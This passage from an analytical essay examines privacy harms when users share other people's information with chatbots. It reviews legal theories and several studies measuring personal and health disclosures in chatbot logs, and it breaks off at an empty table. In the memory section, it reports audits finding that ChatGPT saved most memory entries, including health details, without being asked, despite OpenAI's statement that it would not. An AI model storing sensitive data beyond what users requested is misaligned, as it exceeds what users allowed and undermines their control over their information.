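Citron and Solove support the last step with an English case from the 1840s, *Prince Albert v. Strange*. Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings of their family and shared them with people close to them. A court stopped William Strange from publishing a catalogue describing the etchings. The etchings were not embarrassing, so on this reading the harm was losing control over how far they circulated. The father had also shared something with a person close to him, but his daughter wanted advice, while Strange wanted to reach the public. Citron and Solove's modern examples of lack of control also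 concern companies that broke a privacy statute, so applying the idea to a relative asking for help extends it beyond those examples.

American judges disagree about whether holding data can injure anyone. One federal court dismissed a claim that Google had stored people's biometric data without consent, because Google had not shared it with anyone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked people as potential terrorists, and the Supreme Court found no concrete injury to those whose files the agency had never sent to another business. Yet a federal appeals court accepted that the broadcaster ESPN had harmed a viewer by sharing his data with a third party in breach of a privacy statute. A court could rule either way on a claim by the father. OpenAI has received the letter and passed it to nobody, which resembles the Google case, but his daughter has already given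 it to a third party, which is closer to the ESPN case. These rulings settle only who may sue in a federal court, so a judge could dismiss the father's claim and still think that his daughter should have asked him before sharing the letter.

Some scholars would say that she violated his privacy without harming him. Calo argues in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) that privacy violations and privacy harms can each occur without the other. Aggarwal suggests in *autonomy v autonomy in information* (2024) that regulators could focus on harmful uses of data instead of on processing as such, partly because strict protection can sacrifice benefits. In this case, the benefit might be a tactful conversation that gets an unsafe driver off the road.

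A more everyday objection is that no person has read the letter. Software processed the text and returned advice, and nobody who knows the father has learned of his diagnosis. If the daughter had asked a friend instead, the friend would have learned of it, and most people would consider that normal.

A friend hears a sentence or two and soon forgets the details, but OpenAI stores the whole letter, may reuse it for training or memory, and might have to hand it over to a court. Perhaps nobody will ever look at it, but the father has no way to make sure.

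However, storage and reuse mainly create a risk of other harms. If she deleted the chat and OpenAI erased its copy unread, that risk would be gone, and the only remaining argument would be that the father had no say in the disclosure. That cannot be enough by itself, because he had no say in the conversation over coffee either. If it were enough, people would harm their relatives whenever they asked anyone for advice about them.

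Contextual integrity is a better way to tell the cases apart, because its test is whether the flow of information fits the norms of the setting. A man who tells his daughter about an illness can expect her to confide in her husband or a close friend. He knows roughly who these people are, and he can ask them to be discreet. He probably does not expect a technology company to receive his neurologist's letter on terms that only his daughter has accepted. But norms can change. If everyone comes to assume that their relatives consult chatbots, sharing the letter will no longer violate his expectations, even though he will have no more control over it than he has now.

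The argument is therefore most convincing if the father asked his daughter to keep the diagnosis private, or if the company keeps and reuses the letter. It is weak if she uses a temporary chat and says only that an older relative with slow reactions refuses to stop driving. Removing just his name would protect him less, because the account is in her name and "my father" identifies him almost as well. Even in the stronger cases, the harm to one father may be slight. Citron and Solove acknowledge that many privacy harms are small for each person, but argue that they become serious when companies inflict them on millions of people.

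Suppose the daughter had described her father's illness to her own therapist instead. He would still have had no say, but few people would think she had harmed him, because a therapist has a duty to keep what she hears confidential. The difference is what the recipient may do with the information. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that the statutory confidentiality of licensed clinicians does not extend to chatbots, whose terms of service permit data sharing and training. The daughter has little legal duty of confidentiality either. According to Citron and Solove, the American law on breach of confidence mostly covers professional relationships, such as doctor and patient, and leaves out many family ones. Courts have also refused to impose the duty on companies that hold personal data. The neurologist's duty to keep the diagnosis confidential therefore did not pass to the daughter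 or OpenAI when they received the letter.

Unlike the daughter, the nurse and the attorney owe confidentiality to the patient and the client, so pasting the details can be a breach whatever the provider does next. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed giving technology companies similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". It is uncertain whether this would help the father. In one passage that Citron and Solove quote, Balkin describes duties towards the people whose information a company collects, which would include the father, but in another he mentions only customers and end users.

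### Applying the categories to real incidents

Veitch and colleagues used Citron and Solove's types to classify events reported in the news. They searched six American, British and Australian outlets for 2024 articles containing "privacy" or "surveillance", and kept 178. Each described a harm that resulted when someone lost control over personal information through a practice outside accepted norms. They excluded data breaches and other security failures. They found 257 incidents and traced how the data travelled from the person it concerned to whoever caused the harm. They called each complete path an attack and counted 341. Some attacks caused several harms, so the figures below add up to more than 341.

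| Harm | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Psychological | 135 |
| Explicit images made or shared without consent | 108 |
| Autonomy, through targeted advertising | 37 |
| Autonomy, other | 19 |
| Economic | 33 |
| Reputational | 31 |
| Mass surveillance | 26 |
| Physical, through arrest | 10 |
| Physical, other | 18 |
| Discrimination | 9 |

These numbers reflect what journalists chose to report, and Veitch and colleagues warn against reading them as rates. The numbers are more useful for testing the categories. The researchers kept six of Citron and Solove's seven types of harm and added two, explicit images and mass surveillance. They dropped relationship harm because each case also fitted under psychological or reputational harm. That may suit news stories about stalking and blackmail, but it would miss some of the harm in the scenarios. A father who stops confiding in his daughter has suffered a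 loss even if he feels little distress and his reputation is intact.

Autonomy harm was harder to observe. Of the 56 entries, 37 are cases of targeted advertising, which the researchers counted as an autonomy harm by rule, even if the article described no injury. They required an explicit statement for most other harms, and they accept that advertising may be overrepresented as a result. The study also could not have included the father's case, because its definition of an attack requires an attacker who uses the data to cause harm. If the letter simply sits on a server, there is no attacker and nothing for a newspaper to report.

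Second readers rechecked a sample of articles and agreed with the original decision to include or exclude each one 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the outlet. They disagreed mainly over whether the privacy violation had directly caused the harm, which is also the hardest thing to establish about a chatbot disclosure. The researchers settled the harm categories by discussion, so there is no measure of how often two people working separately would have chosen the same category. Citron and Solove also had trouble with overlap in an earlier draft, which had 14 types of harm. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, lists thwarted expectations, control and autonomy as separate harms in that draft. Solove says that readers found it unwieldy and that many of the categories seemed to overlap.

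People describing their own experiences report many harms that would not make the news. In *Beyond the Legal Lens*, Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025) analysed 369 privacy incidents that 151 Americans reported in an online survey. Many of the harms matched Citron and Solove's types, but the majority involved fear and a loss of psychological safety, which the researchers added to the typology. They concede that they probably count more experiences as harms than legal scholars would. But psychological harm was also the largest category in the news reports, and Zhang and colleagues' codebook does not list it for any scenario. If the father found his letter in his daughter's chat history, he might well start to worry about who else had seen it, long before he lost any money or standing.

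## Counting disclosures in large collections of conversations

Zhang and colleagues' typology is based on 106 conversations, too few to show how common each kind of disclosure is. Measuring that takes thousands of conversations, more than a research team can read closely, so researchers have used language models to label them. One large study detected personally identifiable information (PII) in over 70% of conversations, while another classified 8% as posing a privacy risk.

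### Tasks and topics in WildChat

For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, whose users could reach GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without creating an account. They took only one conversation from each internet address and left out near-duplicates and very short requests. Stories were the most common request in a sample without these filters, because some heavy users asked for so many, but explanations were the most common in the filtered sample. An address doesn't always correspond to one person, though. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes removing 3,099 addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, from a later release of WildChat because they probably belonged to shared networks.

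Mireshghallah and colleagues read 300 varied conversations and listed 21 tasks, including translation, code editing, role-playing and writing emails. They also chose 11 sensitive topics: education, quoted code, fandom, hobbies and habits, finance and business, sex, healthcare, job and visa applications, relationships, emotions and mental health, and politics and religion. GPT-4 then labelled the 5,000 conversations, giving a conversation several labels when more than one applied.

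For each label, the researchers checked 20 conversations to which GPT-4 had applied it. Average accuracy was 89.2% for tasks and 87% for the 11 topics. They dropped three tasks and a twelfth topic, quoted emails and messages, because GPT-4 was right less than 70% of the time. Losing that topic is a serious problem for anyone studying the people mentioned in conversations, since pasted correspondence is an obvious place to find them. Because the researchers checked only conversations that GPT-4 had given a label, they could not tell how many it had missed. If GPT-4 had missed half of the conversations about health, its score for health would have been the same.

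The researchers used Microsoft's Azure AI Language service to detect PII, and it flagged some in over 70% of the conversations. GPT-4 found a sensitive topic in almost 15%. The slides for Mireshghallah's talk *Oversharing with LLMs is underrated* give the share with sensitive information as 21% and do not explain the difference.

The detector found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, which the researchers call unexpected. Both rates are well below the 70% for all conversations, so they do not suggest that these tasks are especially risky. They still matter because someone who wants a letter translated is thinking about the language and may not notice that she is disclosing its contents. Mireshghallah gives different figures in the slides, 6.6% for translation and 20.4% for code editing, which seem to be each task's share of all conversations containing PII.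 Translation requests could often contain PII and still make up a small share of that total if there were few of them.

### What a PII detector misses and what it flags wrongly

A PII detector flags names and numbers whether or not they matter. The following examples come from the conversations that Mireshghallah and colleagues examined.

| Text in the conversation | What the detector flagged | What a reader would notice |
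|---|---|---|
| A question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk | Nothing | The user's drug use |
| A work email reporting that someone has accepted a lower figure | First names | A private business negotiation |
| An erotic story with named characters | Names of people | Possibly invented names, and the user's sexual interests |
| "object.id" in a piece of code | A web address | Ordinary code |
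| A secret key that gives software access to an online service | An international bank account number | A real secret with the wrong label |
| A student's letter inviting a parent to visit the UK | A passport number | A real passport number, along with a visa number and both people's names |

The detector was wrong about passport numbers so often that the researchers left the category out of their results. This made the overall count more accurate, but it also removed a correct detection, the passport number in the student's letter, which was one of the most dangerous disclosures in the sample.

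Stories cause a different problem because they are full of names, ages and places, and a reader often cannot tell whether these come from real people. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a tool for extracting disclosures from WildChat and a similar collection. The developers had to limit the tool to details about the users themselves because the conversations included so many fictional characters.

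WildChat's maintainers used Presidio, the same toolkit as Zhang and colleagues, to remove PII before releasing the data, but it missed a good deal, especially in untidy text. Even successful redaction can leave the most sensitive part of a message in place. In an example from Mireshghallah's slides, a journalist pasted in a WhatsApp conversation with a mother and asked for an article based on it. Presidio had replaced the phone numbers, but the messages still included the ages of the mother's three children, one child's diagnosis, and her request to keep their photographs out of the article. In another example, a teacher asked for a report on a named preschool pupil, and the researchers found the school's website.

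### Scoring shared conversations for risk

Mollaeefar and colleagues tried to count only disclosures of private information and to rate how risky each one was. They used shared links found in search engine indexes and web archives to collect 100,342 conversations, of which 87,035 were with ChatGPT, 10,736 with Gemini and 2,571 with Copilot. They analysed only what users had typed, so they left out any personal details in uploaded files or the chatbots' replies.

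A program first searched for text with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers, and replaced each item with a placeholder. The same email address always got the same placeholder, so the researchers could still see when it recurred. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, then searched the text for disclosures without a fixed format, such as an illness or an employer. The researchers ran the model on their own computer to avoid sending the conversations to another company. They split conversations of more than 20,000 characters into pieces of about 15,000, which the model processed separately.

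The model sorted disclosures into 12 categories: contact details, profile (such as name, age, family and job), official and account identifiers, biometric data, login details, network addresses, financial details, health, location, code and file paths, legal case numbers, and safety matters such as trafficking or a missing child. The researchers left out religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation, because people rarely state them directly and judging what people imply would be subjective. The results might therefore not count a user who asked how to come out to her parents.

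The model also scored each disclosure from 1 to 4 on three scales:

- **Sensitivity** is the harm that could follow if the wrong person saw the information. Public information scores 1, while health records, financial credentials and anything about a child score 4.
- **Identifiability** is how directly the information points to someone. A clue that works only in combination with others scores 1, and an email address scores 4.
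- **Exposure** is how much the user actually revealed. A hypothetical mention scores 1, a reference without the actual detail scores 2, and the detail itself scores 4. A score of 3 is for details with limited distribution, so it did not apply to these public conversations.

The risk is low if no score is above 2, medium if the highest is 3, and high if any score is 4. It becomes critical if the user revealed an actual detail that scores 4 for sensitivity, or one that concerns health or a child.

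Suppose a man writes: "My sister takes lithium for bipolar disorder and owes £6,000 on her credit card. Ask her bank to pause the payments. Her email is ana.ruiz@example.com." The program replaces the email address with a placeholder, and the model might then score the message as follows.

| Detail | Category | Sensitivity | Identifiability | Exposure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Contact | 2 | 4 | 4 | High |
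| Lithium and bipolar disorder | Health | 4 | 1 | 4 | Critical |
| Credit card debt | Financial | 3 | 1 | 4 | High |

If he had said only that his sister had a health problem, exposure would fall to 2, but the risk would still be high because health scores 4 for sensitivity. Even a general question can rate as high. One of the researchers' examples is a request for help with the format of US social security numbers, in which the user reveals no number. The scores would be the same if the man had been writing about himself, so they do not reflect that his sister may not know he has told a chatbot about her illness.

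The model found 9,623 issues in 8,131 conversations (8.1% of the total). The list below gives the most common categories as percentages of the 8,846 issues that fell into a single category. The researchers appear to have calculated their percentages the same way.

| Category | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 | 39% |
| Profile | 2,217 | 25% |
| Official and account identifiers | 1,030 | 12% |
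| Contact details | 829 | 9% |
| Financial details | 447 | 5% |
| Health | 327 | 4% |
| Login details | 250 | 3% |

Profile, identifiers and contact details together make up 46%, although the paper's abstract gives 49% for user identifiers. The 4% for health is a share of the issues found, not of all conversations. The model would have found health details in only about 1% of conversations, even if all 762 issues that fell into several categories also involved health.

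The model rated 76% of the issues as low risk and 23% as high or critical. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the rules, under which any actual detail in a public conversation scores 4 for exposure and so cannot be low risk. Either most of the issues involved no actual detail, or the model did not follow the rules consistently. In one published example, the model gave a business email address 2 for identifiability instead of 4, which suggests the second explanation.

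Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations. They found private disclosures in 100, and the model had flagged 69 of those. It had also flagged 14 of the other 100. The model reported locations about twice as often as the experts did, often because it treated city names as private, and it missed many jobs and employers. Location's lead may therefore be partly due to the model's mistakes.

The disclosures the model missed affect the headline figure more. It left 117 of the 200 conversations unflagged, and the experts found a disclosure in 31 of those. If these 117 were typical of all unflagged conversations, about 31% of the whole collection would contain a private disclosure, nearly four times the published rate of 8%. They may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately included conversations with and without issues and do not explain how they selected them. But Mollaeefar and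 colleagues regard 8% as a lower bound, partly because people presumably shared conversations they thought suitable for others to see.

### Why 70% and 8% can both be right

Most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. The Azure service flags the names of people and organisations whether or not they are private, so a question about Toyota's history could count towards the 70%. Mollaeefar and colleagues told their model to ignore public figures and well-known places. In a test they wrote, it also ignored a question about a television character's illness, whereas a PII detector would probably flag the character's name. Such differences can change the count a great deal, since nearly half of the flagged conversations that Zhang and colleagues read contained no real PII.

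The people who contributed the conversations also differed. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people used WildChat for erotic stories and other requests that might have got them banned from OpenAI's own service, whereas people who create shared links choose what to show. However, the same Azure detector found PII in most of a sample of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, which users had also chosen to share. This suggests that the choice of what to count matters more than who contributed, but the collections differ in too many ways to be sure. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that its own comparison of shared links with WildChat also reflects differences in collection method, users' location and chatbot version.

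The maintainers' earlier redaction of PII from WildChat cannot explain the gap, because it presumably lowered the 70% figure and so narrowed the gap.

More recent studies have used complete histories donated by ChatGPT users, so they don't rely on a special website or on conversations that people chose to publish. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries for their histories. These conversations averaged 6 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in the later release of WildChat. GPT-4o found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of exchanges. Its judgments about personal data matched human labels 79% of the time on a sample.

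*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports that 34.5% of 1.24 million messages in another set of donated histories, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, contained personal information. Jobs and education made up 25% of these disclosures, lifestyle and habits 19%, and mood and personality 12%. But the researchers instructed the labelling model to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly say otherwise. A question about gout could therefore count as a disclosure of the user's own illness, even if she was asking for her father or for a biology class. The paper also does not make clear whether this model processed every message or only those an earlier filter had flagged.

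| Study | Conversations | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | WildChat, English | Anything a PII detector flagged | Over 70% of conversations |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | WildChat, English | Any of 11 sensitive topics | Almost 15% of conversations |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Public shared links | Private disclosures in 12 categories | 8% of conversations |
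| Karnam and colleagues | Donated ChatGPT histories | Personal data as EU law defines it | 35% of conversations, 22% of exchanges |
| Zaman and Garimella | Donated ChatGPT histories | 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |

One of the two figures of about 35% is a share of conversations and the other is a share of messages. A conversation counts as soon as any message in it contains a disclosure, so the rates differ more when measured by single exchange or message, at 22% and 34.5%. The choice of topic can change the results just as much. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information in 21% of donated conversations, compared with 1% or less in the shared links. None of these figures is the true rate of disclosure among chatbot users. The donated histories probably come closest to ordinary use, but they cover only people willing to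 sell their chats to researchers.

### Whether people lower their guard in long conversations

Mollaeefar and colleagues found disclosures in 20% of the 2,036 conversations long enough to split into pieces, about 2.5 times the rate for the whole collection. They suggest that people may lose awareness of privacy as a conversation goes on, but longer conversations also have more room for disclosures.

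To see how much difference this could make, suppose that every stretch of text is equally likely to contain a disclosure. Users typed an average of 2,626 characters per conversation, and 8.1% of conversations contained a disclosure. The expected rate for a conversation with 15,000 characters would then be at least:

1 − (1 − 0.081)^(15,000 / 2,626) ≈ 0.38

The actual rate was 20%. Length alone would therefore predict a larger increase than the researchers observed, so the increase can be explained without assuming that people became less careful. Long conversations apparently contain fewer disclosures per page, perhaps because many are mostly pasted code or manuscripts. The model may also miss more disclosures in them.

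The researchers also found that the most serious disclosures occurred in the longest conversations. This is partly because they gave each conversation the highest score from any of its pieces, so a conversation with 18 pieces had many more chances to receive a critical score, including a mistaken one, than a conversation with two.

Their finding that 60% of disclosures came in the last quarter of long conversations seems more telling, because it compares parts of the same conversation. However, the calculation inflates the last quarter's share when a conversation has few messages. The researchers divided each message's number by the total, so the messages in a three-message conversation fall at 33%, 67% and 100%, which puts none in the first quarter and a third in the last. A long conversation can have few messages, for example if someone pasted in three large documents, and the paper does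 not report how many messages the long conversations contained. This effect may not explain the whole 60%, but it makes the jump at the end less surprising.

People could also become less careful over months of use. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, the first half of a user's messages contained 52.2% of the disclosures on average, which is close to an even spread. Half of the users had disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. Karnam and colleagues, however, report that the share of participants who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% early in the dataset to over 90% by mid-2025, and that participants disclosed more kinds of it. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign of growing trust, but people may also have been using ChatGPT more, and someone who sends more messages is more likely to disclose something at least once. The two results are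 compatible if people disclosed at a steady rate per message but sent more messages.

How people treated the chatbot provides better evidence of a lowered guard. Participants disclosed personal data in over 35% of exchanges in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. The subject may explain some of this difference. About a quarter of companion conversations concerned mental health, and more than half of all conversations about mental health contained personal data. Job searches and email drafting also had rates above 50%, but people who ask a chatbot to improve a CV disclose their work history because the task requires it, not necessarily because they have lowered their guard.

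### Tasks, topics and data types compared with contexts and purposes

These studies supply the counts that Zhang and colleagues' typology lacks. They also allow several labels per conversation, which avoids having to choose a single topic. The conversation in which the nurse pasted in an email about a patient with HIV might have "writing communications" as its task, "healthcare" as a topic, and both "health" and "contact details" as data types.

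Mireshghallah and colleagues' tasks are close to the typology's purposes, but more specific. "Translation" and "writing communications" would both probably count as generating content, although they tend to involve different information. Requests for emails and messages more often touched on business, job applications and relationships. A company could use this kind of pattern to warn users before they disclosed something, since it would know the task as soon as it read the request.

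Classifying disclosures by data type is most useful when the information itself can cause harm. A thief can use a password whether its owner pasted it into a chatbot at work or at home. The 250 issues involving login details are therefore a reasonable place to look for possible fraud, but they don't show how many frauds occurred.

The data type alone is not enough to identify reputational, relationship or autonomy harm. The label "health" would apply to both the nurse's email and a message about her own migraine, but the email is about someone else, a patient to whom she has a professional duty. None of the machine-labelled studies records whether a disclosure broke such a duty. *Trust No Bot* did use GPT-4 to list who was involved in each sensitive disclosure, but it published no totals.

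Karnam and colleagues come closest to counting the people whom users mention. In the chat histories they studied, information about family or friends was the second most common type of personal data, at 12.8% of exchanges, just behind location at 12.9%. These percentages are probably of exchanges that contained personal data, not of all exchanges, because the five most common types add up to almost 60% and only 22% of all exchanges contained any personal data. The category leaves out patients, clients and colleagues, so the share of exchanges that mention other people is probably higher.

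## Health details in donated ChatGPT histories and in its memory

Health details were rare in the shared links, but donated histories also include conversations that people would not choose to show. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a September 2026 audit, Zaman and Hoque searched for health details in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also examined what ChatGPT had saved about these people.

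### How people donated their histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited ChatGPT users for *How People Use ChatGPT* through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant exported their complete history, and a script on their own device removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. Participants also gave their age and gender, and were paid in line with the local minimum wage. Zaman and Hoque add that software scanned the messages on arrival and replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels.

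Everyone in the full collection did paid work online. Two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Someone in treatment for an addiction might well have refused to take part, or deleted conversations about it first, so the audit probably understates the most sensitive disclosures.

The full collection contained 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people. Zaman and Hoque say they left out people who had sent 10 messages or fewer. This cannot be the only exclusion, because the 195 missing people could have had at most 1,950 conversations under that rule, and 23,533 are missing. The paper does not explain the rest.

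### Seven categories and a five-point score

The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3, a language model they could run offline, to analyze the users' side of each conversation. The model selected the one category that posed the greatest privacy risk and scored the conversation from 1 (no personal health data) to 5 (extreme risk). The examples below paraphrase those in the paper, where the researchers had replaced identifying details with fictional ones.

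| Category | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct clinical identifiers | Lab results with a patient number and a doctor's name | 5 |
| Stigmatised conditions, such as HIV, mental illness or drug use | How long a flare-up lasts after an HIV diagnosis | 5 |
| Named hospitals, clinics or doctors | A search for a heart specialist near downtown Chicago | 4 |
| Symptoms and physical state | A sharp pain in the lower abdomen | 3 |
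| Living conditions that affect health | Black mould in a flat, and no money for fresh food | 3 |
| Age, gender or job, given as medical context | A retired woman of 68 asks for gentle exercises | 2 |
| Lifestyle and wellness | Four cups of coffee a day and five hours' sleep | 2 |

The score therefore depends mainly on the subject and only loosely on how easily a stranger could identify the user. The question about HIV is in the highest-risk group even though it gives no age, place or name. As in Zaman and Garimella's study, the researchers told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user said otherwise.

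Two of the researchers checked 200 cases and agreed on whether the model was right in 188 of them. After discussing the other 12, they put its accuracy at 94%. Most mistakes involved conversations that mentioned both a symptom and a local clinic. The check supports the labels, but the researchers reviewed answers the model had already justified, so they were more likely to agree than if they had labelled the conversations themselves. They also judged the answers against the same rules, so the 94% does not measure how many of the illnesses were the users' own.

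### What people disclosed

Zaman and Hoque report personal health data in 38,165 conversations, or 21.31%, and none in 141,229. These counts add up to 337 more than the sample. Only 37,828 conversations scored above 1, which is also 337 fewer than the reported health count. The model probably gave 337 conversations both a health category and a "no risk" score of 1, and the researchers counted them in both groups. Removing them from the health count lowers the rate only to 21.1%.

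Two-thirds of the health conversations scored only 2, for details such as a user's age or diet. Another 5,920 scored 3, and 6,532 (3.62% of all conversations, according to the paper) scored 4 or 5. About 7% of all conversations therefore involved a symptom, a health problem linked to living conditions, or something more sensitive. Most people would probably say the share containing medical details is closer to 7% than to 21%.

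The redaction makes the scores of 4 and 5 harder to interpret. Software had replaced names and places with generic labels before the model read the messages, but the model still reported a specific hospital, clinic or doctor in 8.57% of the health conversations. If the software missed these names, it presumably caught others, so the true share is higher. If the model counted the generic labels as names, some of these conversations may not have identified a provider.

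Women mentioned health in 26.9% of their conversations and men in 18.2%. The share of conversations scoring 4 or 5 was 4.1% for women and 3.4% for men. Zaman and Hoque attribute this gap largely to women reporting more symptoms, but a symptom scores only 3 under their rules. Women's health conversations fell into the three highest-risk categories less often than men's (16.1% against 20.0%), so women seem to have had more high-risk conversations because they talked about health more.

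Brazil had the highest rates, with health details in 33.1% of conversations and a high-risk score of 4 or 5 in 5.5%. The high-risk share was 3.4% in Nigeria and 3.2% in both India and Pakistan. Brazil's having the largest proportion of women cannot explain the gap, since the high-risk share for women in the whole sample was only 4.1%. Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits for public healthcare lead Brazilians to consult ChatGPT instead. This is plausible, but they had no data on participants' access to a doctor.

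They also describe Pakistanis as unusually reserved and say that 86.3% of their chats posed no risk, but that figure comes from the memory results. The figure for chats was 81.9%, slightly below Nigeria's 82.4%, so the audit gives no reason to think that people in Pakistan disclosed less. Nigeria's figure may be too high, because the model could not read Nigerian languages such as Hausa.

### What ChatGPT saved without a request

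ChatGPT exports used to include a record of each addition to the user's saved memories. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 such entries for 766 people, and suggest that some of the other users had turned memory off. To see whether users had asked for these entries, they searched the message just before each one for a command such as "remember this", or an equivalent in Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, allowing for typing errors. They found a command before 4.64% of the entries, and ChatGPT had saved the other 95.36% without an explicit request.

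The search would miss requests in Hausa or with unexpected wording, but these would have to be very common to change the result much. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figure for 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. Only 84 of their 2,050 entries (4%) followed a request. But both teams used keyword lists, so they may have missed the same kinds of request.

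Zaman and Hoque say the result contradicts OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. But OpenAI also said on its help page that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, as Dash and colleagues point out, so unprompted saving did not in itself break a promise. However, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, including health information, unless the user asked, yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of their participants.

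The larger audit supports them, although it does not report how many health entries users asked ChatGPT to save. Its model gave 380 entries a score of 3 or more, and users asked for only about 327 entries on any subject, so ChatGPT must have saved at least about 53 of the 380 without being asked. If people asked it to remember health details no more often than other things, the number would be about 360.

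### How a passing symptom becomes a lasting trait

One of the audit's example entries begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever" and also mentions shortness of breath when walking. Someone with a chest infection might have described these symptoms in March to find out whether to see a doctor. Because the entry is in the present tense and has no date, ChatGPT could still treat her as ill when she asks for a running plan in August. Another entry records that a user receives treatment for opioid addiction and keeps track of a methadone clinic's opening hours. A partner might have to scroll through hundreds of messages to find this in a chat log, but it takes up only one line in a list of memories.

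These examples do not show how much ChatGPT changed the users' meaning, because the researchers did not print the messages behind them. If the user had written that her cough had lasted for months, "persistent" was a fair description. Dash and colleagues did compare entries with what users had typed, using GPT-4o as a judge, and found that 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased the user, 14% followed logically, and 9% had weak support or none. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that he liked Nirvana. A similar guess about health could lead ChatGPT to record a diagnosis for a user who had only asked about her sister's lithium.

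Dash and colleagues also found that memory entries tended to record lasting characteristics. Of the entries that described a state of mind, 73% contained a wish or preference and only 14% an emotion. Similarly, in the audit, symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in conversations but 4% of those in memory. ChatGPT apparently left out most passing symptoms, but any it saved could remain in memory after the illness had ended.

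OpenAI has since replaced this system for most users. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the new version, describes the old one as relying on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember something. That seems inconsistent with two audits in which about 95% of entries followed no such instruction. The new system works in the background, draws on many conversations and updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a trip planned for July becomes a trip the user took in July. The cough might become an illness the user had in March, which would be more accurate but still a health record. Users now see a summary by default instead of separate entries. Zaman and Hoque believe that exports no longer contain the entries. If they are right, other researchers could not repeat the audit on the current system.

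### Whether memory adds to the risk

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory makes users easier to re-identify and disproportionately keeps high-risk medical details, but their figures give only limited support for this.

| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| Labelled as health disclosures | 21.31% | 41.11% |
| Scored above "no risk" | 21.1% | 18.3% |
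| Scored 4 or 5 | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16.02% | 4.31% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.13% | 4.66% |

Of the 2,899 memory entries with a health label, 1,608 scored "no risk", so the 41% is weak evidence that memory concentrates health information. Most of the labelled entries recorded the user's age, gender or job, which ChatGPT might have saved for reasons unrelated to health. By risk score, health details were slightly less common in memory than in conversations, and the high-risk share was almost the same in both.

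The scores are not entirely reliable either. Under the researchers' rules, all 203 memory entries with a clinical identifier or a stigmatised condition should have scored 5, but only 96 did. Using the categories instead of the scores, 5.5% of memory entries and 3.9% of conversations were high-risk. Stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of health disclosures in memory than in conversations, but a slightly larger share of everything examined (1.9% of entries and 1.7% of conversations). Symptoms were rarer in memory by both measures.

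A memory entry was at most somewhat more likely than a conversation to contain something high-risk. Only 256 memory entries scored 4 or 5, compared with 6,532 conversations. Anyone who had both the chat log and the memory would learn little from the memory that wasn't already in the log.

The better argument is that memory puts facts from different months in one place. A job mentioned in one chat, a town in another and a diagnosis in a third might identify someone when no single conversation would. The audit did not test this, because the model scored the entries from each conversation separately. A proper test would combine all of a person's entries and estimate how many people could fit them.

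### Which health privacy laws apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, protects health information only when certain organizations hold it. According to CyberScoop, these are healthcare providers, health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and business associates that handle such data for them. If a patient copies a blood test result into ChatGPT, the hospital still has to protect its own copy, but HIPAA does not cover OpenAI's. OpenAI said in an earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that HIPAA "does not apply to consumer health products". It does offer the contracts that HIPAA requires with its products for hospitals and clinicians.

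The United States has no general privacy law, as the privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Some states have passed their own privacy laws, and OpenAI accepts in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that information people provide through its health feature may count as consumer health data under laws in Washington and Nevada. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category, and its right of access allowed Dash and colleagues' participants to obtain their histories from OpenAI. Brazil and India have data protection laws too, but Zaman and Hoque did not examine whether ChatGPT's memory complied with them.

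For many American users, the main protection is therefore the company's own policy, as MedCity News (2026) points out. The company can change it.

### Health features and their changing terms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched health products between January and March 2026, according to IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*. OpenAI has already changed its product's terms twice.

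OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space where a small group of users could connect medical records and fitness apps. In July, the company opened a redesigned version to users across the United States and dropped the separate space. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space. The privacy notice changed the rules on training again in November.

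| | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
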